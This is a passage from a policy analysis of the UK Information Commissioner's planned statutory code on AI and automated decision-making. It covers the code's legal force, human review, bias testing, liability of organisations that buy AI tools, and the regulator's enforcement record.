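People who have written about the code disagree, at least in their wording, about whether it will be binding. Murray, the minister who announced the regulations, called codes of this kind non-binding. Ward, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, wrote that the code "will set binding expectations" for organisations that develop and deploy AI. Arnold & Porter don't call the code binding, but they describe its expected status as "a materially different order of obligation from non-binding guidance", because courts and the regulator will have to take it into account.

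Under section 127 of the 2018 Act, *Effect of codes issued under section 125(4)*, a failure to follow a code does not by itself make anyone liable to legal proceedings. Suppose the code is in force and the retailer from the earlier example rejects 800 job applicants by machine. If one of them sues, she can't rely on a breach of the code alone. She has to argue that the retailer broke the law, for example by denying her the explanation and human intervention that Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires.

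The retailer replies that Article 22C doesn't apply, because a recruiter glanced over the list of rejections and approved it. The court has to decide whether this was meaningful human involvement. If the code keeps the test in the draft ADM guidance, under which a reviewer should properly consider each person's case, the applicant can put that passage in evidence. The court must take the passage into account if it was in force at the relevant time and the court considers it relevant.

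The court decides what the legislation means, so it doesn't have to agree with the passage. It could adopt the regulator's test, find that the rejection was automated and rule that the retailer broke Article 22C. It could also decide that the test is stricter than the UK GDPR requires and find for the retailer, even though the retailer ignored the code. Judges will probably be reluctant to reject the regulator's test, since the regulator has expertise in the subject and Parliament will have had a chance to reject the code.

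The applicant could complain to the regulator instead of suing. The regulator must also take the code into account when it uses its powers. It could fine the retailer for breaking Article 22C, but not for breaching the code alone. This duty can also help an employer that has followed the code, because the regulator must consider the relevant passages before deciding that the employer has broken the law. However, section 127 does not make compliance with the code a complete defence.

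Murray is therefore right that the code will not bind organisations, and Ward's phrase is misleading if readers take it to mean that the code creates legal duties. But Ward's practical point that the code will be the standard for judging organisations is sound. An employer that departs from it should expect to have to explain why its own approach still meets the law. The new obligation is on courts and the regulator, which must consider the code. Section 127 creates no such obligation for ordinary guidance.

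If the retailer rejected the applicant in 2026 and her case came to court in 2028, the court would have no duty to consider a code that came into force in between. Section 127 wouldn't forbid the court from considering it, but the applicant would have to persuade it to do so.

Some of the code may also go further than the law. Section 124A defines good practice as what the regulator considers desirable in the interests of data subjects and others, including but not limited to complying with the law. The regulator could, for instance, recommend that employers compare how often their tools reject men and women. An employer that didn't do so would not be breaking the law for that reason alone, but an applicant who claimed that the tool was unfair could cite the recommendation in court. The regulator should therefore mark which passages restate legal duties and which are advice, so that employers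 can tell them apart without hiring a lawyer.

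## What do businesses, campaigners and Parliament want from it?

Nobody outside the regulator has had a draft of the code to respond to, so most of the demands so far are brief. The fuller comments concern the draft ADM guidance, and few organisations have published theirs. Open Rights Group, Public Law Project, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the TUC and techUK don't appear to have done so. The ICO's *ADM Guidance Consultation* asked respondents whether the regulator could contact them about the code, so there should be another chance to comment.

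### Certainty and a single set of rules

In January 2026 the Technology Secretary and the Business Secretary jointly asked the ICO for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation". The ICO replied in May that its work on the code and on AI agents would give businesses "greater regulatory certainty". It had already committed to a single set of rules for developing or using AI products, according to *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments* (2026) by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. techUK "eagerly awaits" more information about the code and has offered to have its members test proposals.

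The evidence that uncertainty about the rules holds businesses back is only suggestive. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 34% of larger firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adopting AI. But a firm can understand a rule and still dislike the cost of following it. Clearer rules won't help that firm, and they may be unwelcome to an employer who learns from them that its hiring tool makes automated decisions.

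techUK's *Briefing on automated decision making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* lists "initial credit eligibility checks" as a low-risk use, and mortgage reviews and employment decisions as high-risk ones. Under the draft guidance, organisations should look for serious effects on people's finances, so a lender's eligibility check that turns someone away might well be a significant decision. The regulator can clarify this in the code, but it may not adopt techUK's view.

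The code cannot deliver a single set of rules, because an employer would still have to comply with the Equality Act, which a different regulator enforces. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, described a more modest plan in evidence on 4 February 2026, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). He wanted to take the existing guidance on automated decisions and "bring that all into one central code", which is feasible.

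The law may also change again. The UK government's call for evidence, *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies*, acknowledges that AI may test how data protection rules apply in practice. Malcolm gave the example of deleting data from a trained model, where the regulator could use the code to explain which filters or blocks it would accept instead, but not to rewrite the right to deletion.

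### Worked examples, especially on bias

When the ICO announced the code, business lawyer Jonathan Kirsop of Pinsent Masons hoped it would include practical examples and detailed guidance. His colleague Lauro Fava said the key words were "clear and practical", because organisations find much of the existing guidance on bias, including guidance from other bodies, hard to apply.

Fava's main example was the conflict between fairness and data minimisation, the duty to hold no more personal data than a purpose requires. The retailer with 1,000 job applicants doesn't need to know anyone's ethnicity to choose whom to hire, but without that information it can't easily tell whether its tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group than another. Malcolm similarly told the Joint Committee that minimising data sometimes creates more bias.

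The code can meet this demand, since both duties already exist and organisations want to know how to reconcile them. The regulator has made a start with recruiters. It expects them to test regularly for biased outputs, and its suggestions include asking developers about their own tests and considering monthly reviews, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*.

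A worked example would show how hard a monthly review can be. The retailer's tool passes 200 of its 1,000 applicants, or 20%. Suppose it passes two of the 20 applicants from a small ethnic minority, which is half the overall rate. A tool that gave every applicant the same 20% chance would still pass two or fewer of those 20 people about one time in five. The retailer can't tell from advice to test regularly whether it should investigate now, combine several months of results or ask the supplier for data from its other customers.

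Fava warned that when developers or their customers intervene to correct a bias, the application may stop behaving as its users expect. The code could therefore recommend retesting the application after any correction, and give an example of a correction that went wrong.

### Help for organisations that buy AI tools

Arnold & Porter warn that an organisation that buys an AI system remains responsible for how it uses people's data, and that many supplier agreements still lack terms on matters such as training data and model updates. A small firm or a council may have to explain a decision made by a system it didn't design and can't inspect.

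Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, thinks it is unfair that AI developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. In its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, it said developers had "far too much freedom" to do this. Those organisations often have less power and fewer resources than developers, and are not best placed to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

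The code can't move liability from one company to another. But it must cover the development of AI, so the regulator could set out what a good developer gives its customers, such as test results for different demographic groups and notice of changes to the model. A customer could then point to the code when negotiating a contract. This would probably help a government department more than a firm with ten employees, which has little choice but to accept the supplier's standard terms.

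The regulator also plans separate guidance on buying AI tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*. This guidance should be easier to update than the code. Local government already has legal help from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, which explain the law on automated decisions in LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026).

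Public bodies have a lot at stake in the code. According to the ICO, the government's register of algorithmic tools had more than 100 entries by November 2025, including tools for scoring risk in Universal Credit claims. Not all of these tools make decisions without a human. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that its systems for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

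Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, gave the Joint Committee an example of how such systems fail. The tax authority had tried to identify people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. She said that 63% of the people it identified had not left permanently. Some might have returned over the Irish land border or never taken their flight. The code could advise public bodies to check for gaps like these in their data before they stop anyone's payments.

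### Real human review and usable explanations

Industry and campaigners agree on more than their language suggests. techUK supported the 2025 reform but also said that a right to human review must play a role in significant decisions. The two sides disagree mainly about which decisions are significant and how much the human reviewer has to do.

Surveys suggest that the public wants people involved in decisions. The ICO drew on several surveys for its June 2025 strategy but did not give their sample sizes. In a 2023 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 61% of people worried that AI would be worse than human recruiters at assessing individual circumstances. In the ICO's own 2025 research, 54% of adults had some concern that police use of facial recognition would affect civil liberties and privacy.

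The ICO has since cited a 2024 government survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. That figure seems to combine mild unease with strong opposition. Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* cites a narrower Totaljobs survey of 2,002 UK workers, in which 62% felt uncomfortable applying for a job if AI ran the entire process. These results support a demand for human review, but none shows that most people want to ban automated decisions.

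The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, went further in its response to the draft ADM guidance. EPIC (2026) sees a "massive loophole" in rules that apply only when there is no meaningful human involvement, because a person could press a button after the machine had made the real decision. The regulator's draft largely addresses this by not counting token approval as involvement. But the problem remains in practice because organisations judge their own human involvement, and the ICO's recruitment study found that many judge it generously.

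This also casts doubt on one of the regulator's figures. Only 1% of UK businesses reported using ADM in 2024, which the ICO takes to mean that many systems retain some human involvement. But businesses that misunderstand the test will also misreport in a survey whether they use ADM.

EPIC's objection about the effort of challenging a decision is harder to answer. A person has to find the right process, gather evidence and wait, perhaps without housing or food support. A successful challenge may also come too late if the employer has already filled the job, because the law doesn't require employers to keep a vacancy open. The code could still recommend, as good practice, that employers allow time for challenges before filling a post, or that public bodies keep paying a benefit during a review.

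EPIC also wants organisations to stop using automated decision-making on children altogether. The code can't ban this, because the 2025 Act allows these decisions subject to safeguards. The regulator could set demanding expectations for children's data and discourage specific uses, but only legislation could ban them all.

The British and Irish Law, Education and Technology Association (BILETA), an academic body, focused its response to the draft guidance on meaningful human involvement, explanations and protection against profiling. It sought a balance between innovation and "rigorous legal safeguards" (BILETA, 2026). The code could recommend the group-level monitoring that trade unions asked for at the ICO's recruitment roundtable.

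### A new law

Some critics want more than a code can provide. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the Joint Committee that the government's optimism about AI and the 2025 Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reported. The regulator can interpret the remaining protections strictly but can't restore those that Parliament removed.

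The Joint Committee called for an AI Bill, a new AI regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. At the February hearing, one of its members, Baroness Chakrabarti, compared AI to medicines, which need approval before anyone can sell them. Organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk processing, but Malcolm confirmed that it had no such power over AI, and the code won't give it one.

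The government missed its two-month deadline to respond to the committee's report and made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Privacy International and other groups have since written to the Prime Minister. Privacy Laws & Business noted that the long-promised AI Bill had still not appeared by November. The longer the bill takes, the more people will look to the code for protections it has no power to create.

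### Will the regulator enforce the law?

Many campaigners think the ICO's guidance matters less than its reluctance to punish anyone. On 21 November 2025 more than 70 organisations and experts asked the Commons technology committee for an inquiry into what they called a "collapse in enforcement activity". Their letter, Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner’s Performance* (2025), followed the ICO's decision not to formally investigate the Ministry of Defence over a leak of Afghans' personal data. According to The Record's *UK privacy regulator has seen ‘collapse in enforcement activity,’ rights coalition says*, the signatories blamed weak enforcement for an 11% rise in reported breaches and an 8% rise in complaints. It may have contributed to both, but these figures alone aren't enough to establish that.

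The ICO's lack of formal orders is stronger evidence. The academic David Erdos (2025) pointed out in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25* that it issued no enforcement notices under the UK GDPR that year. These notices can require an organisation to change what it does. For automated decisions they may matter more than fines, because an order to fix a hiring tool protects later applicants.

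Open Rights Group's campaign page *Reset the ICO* says the ICO took "regulatory action" in one of the 25,582 complaints it received in 2024. This suggests that a rejected job applicant who complains has little chance of seeing the employer penalised, though it doesn't mean the ICO ignored the other complaints. The ICO reached 36,196 decisions on complaints in 2024/25, according to Lewis Silkin's *Data, decisions and a new direction* (2025).

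The ICO's *Performance overview* shows that complaints then rose by 81% in one year. Fines rose even faster, according to figures from MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026).

| Year | Data protection complaints | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 39,721 | Almost £16 million |
| 2024/25 | 42,315 | £4.4 million |
| 2025/26 | 76,743 | £33.8 million, of which £18.3 million was under appeal |

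The word "collapse" no longer fits the regulator's record on fines, at least. But Reddit's fine of more than £14 million made up over 40% of the latest total, and the other companies MLex names as subjects of investigations are X, TikTok and Imgur. An employer with a poorly supervised hiring tool would learn little from these cases about its own chances of a fine. The fines also haven't satisfied people whose complaints led to no action. In June 2026 critics threatened legal action and called the regulator's new system for sorting complaints a "digital bin", according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

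The regulator replies that it gets better results by acting early. Malcolm told the Joint Committee that working with developers at the start was among the most effective things the ICO did, and that it had to focus its resources where they would have most impact. He said the ICO's powers were sufficient and that it would not hesitate to use them. The 2025 Act adds powers to compel witnesses and to demand technical reports at a company's expense, which could help the regulator examine a biased tool.

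The regulator has had some successes, including the changes it secured from ten AI developers, reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), and the promises it won from employers in the recruitment study. But it can talk individually to ten developers much more easily than to every employer with a hiring tool. The code could reach employers the regulator never speaks to, if they had a reason to follow it.

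Individuals can't easily fill the gap by suing. Stephenson told the committee about an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He could afford to go to court only because her organisation supported him. Open Rights Group wants public interest groups to be able to bring challenges and people to have a right to appeal. Both rights would make the code more useful, but the regulator can't create them through the code.

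Scotland's biometrics commissioner has signed the group's petition and hopes the new Information Commission will enforce the law more actively (Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, *Commissioner signs petition to reset the ICO*). Even without more enforcement, the code should help employers that have misunderstood the rules, but it will have less effect on those that understand them and have decided that proper human review costs too much. A few well-publicised cases against such employers would give the others a reason to read the code.
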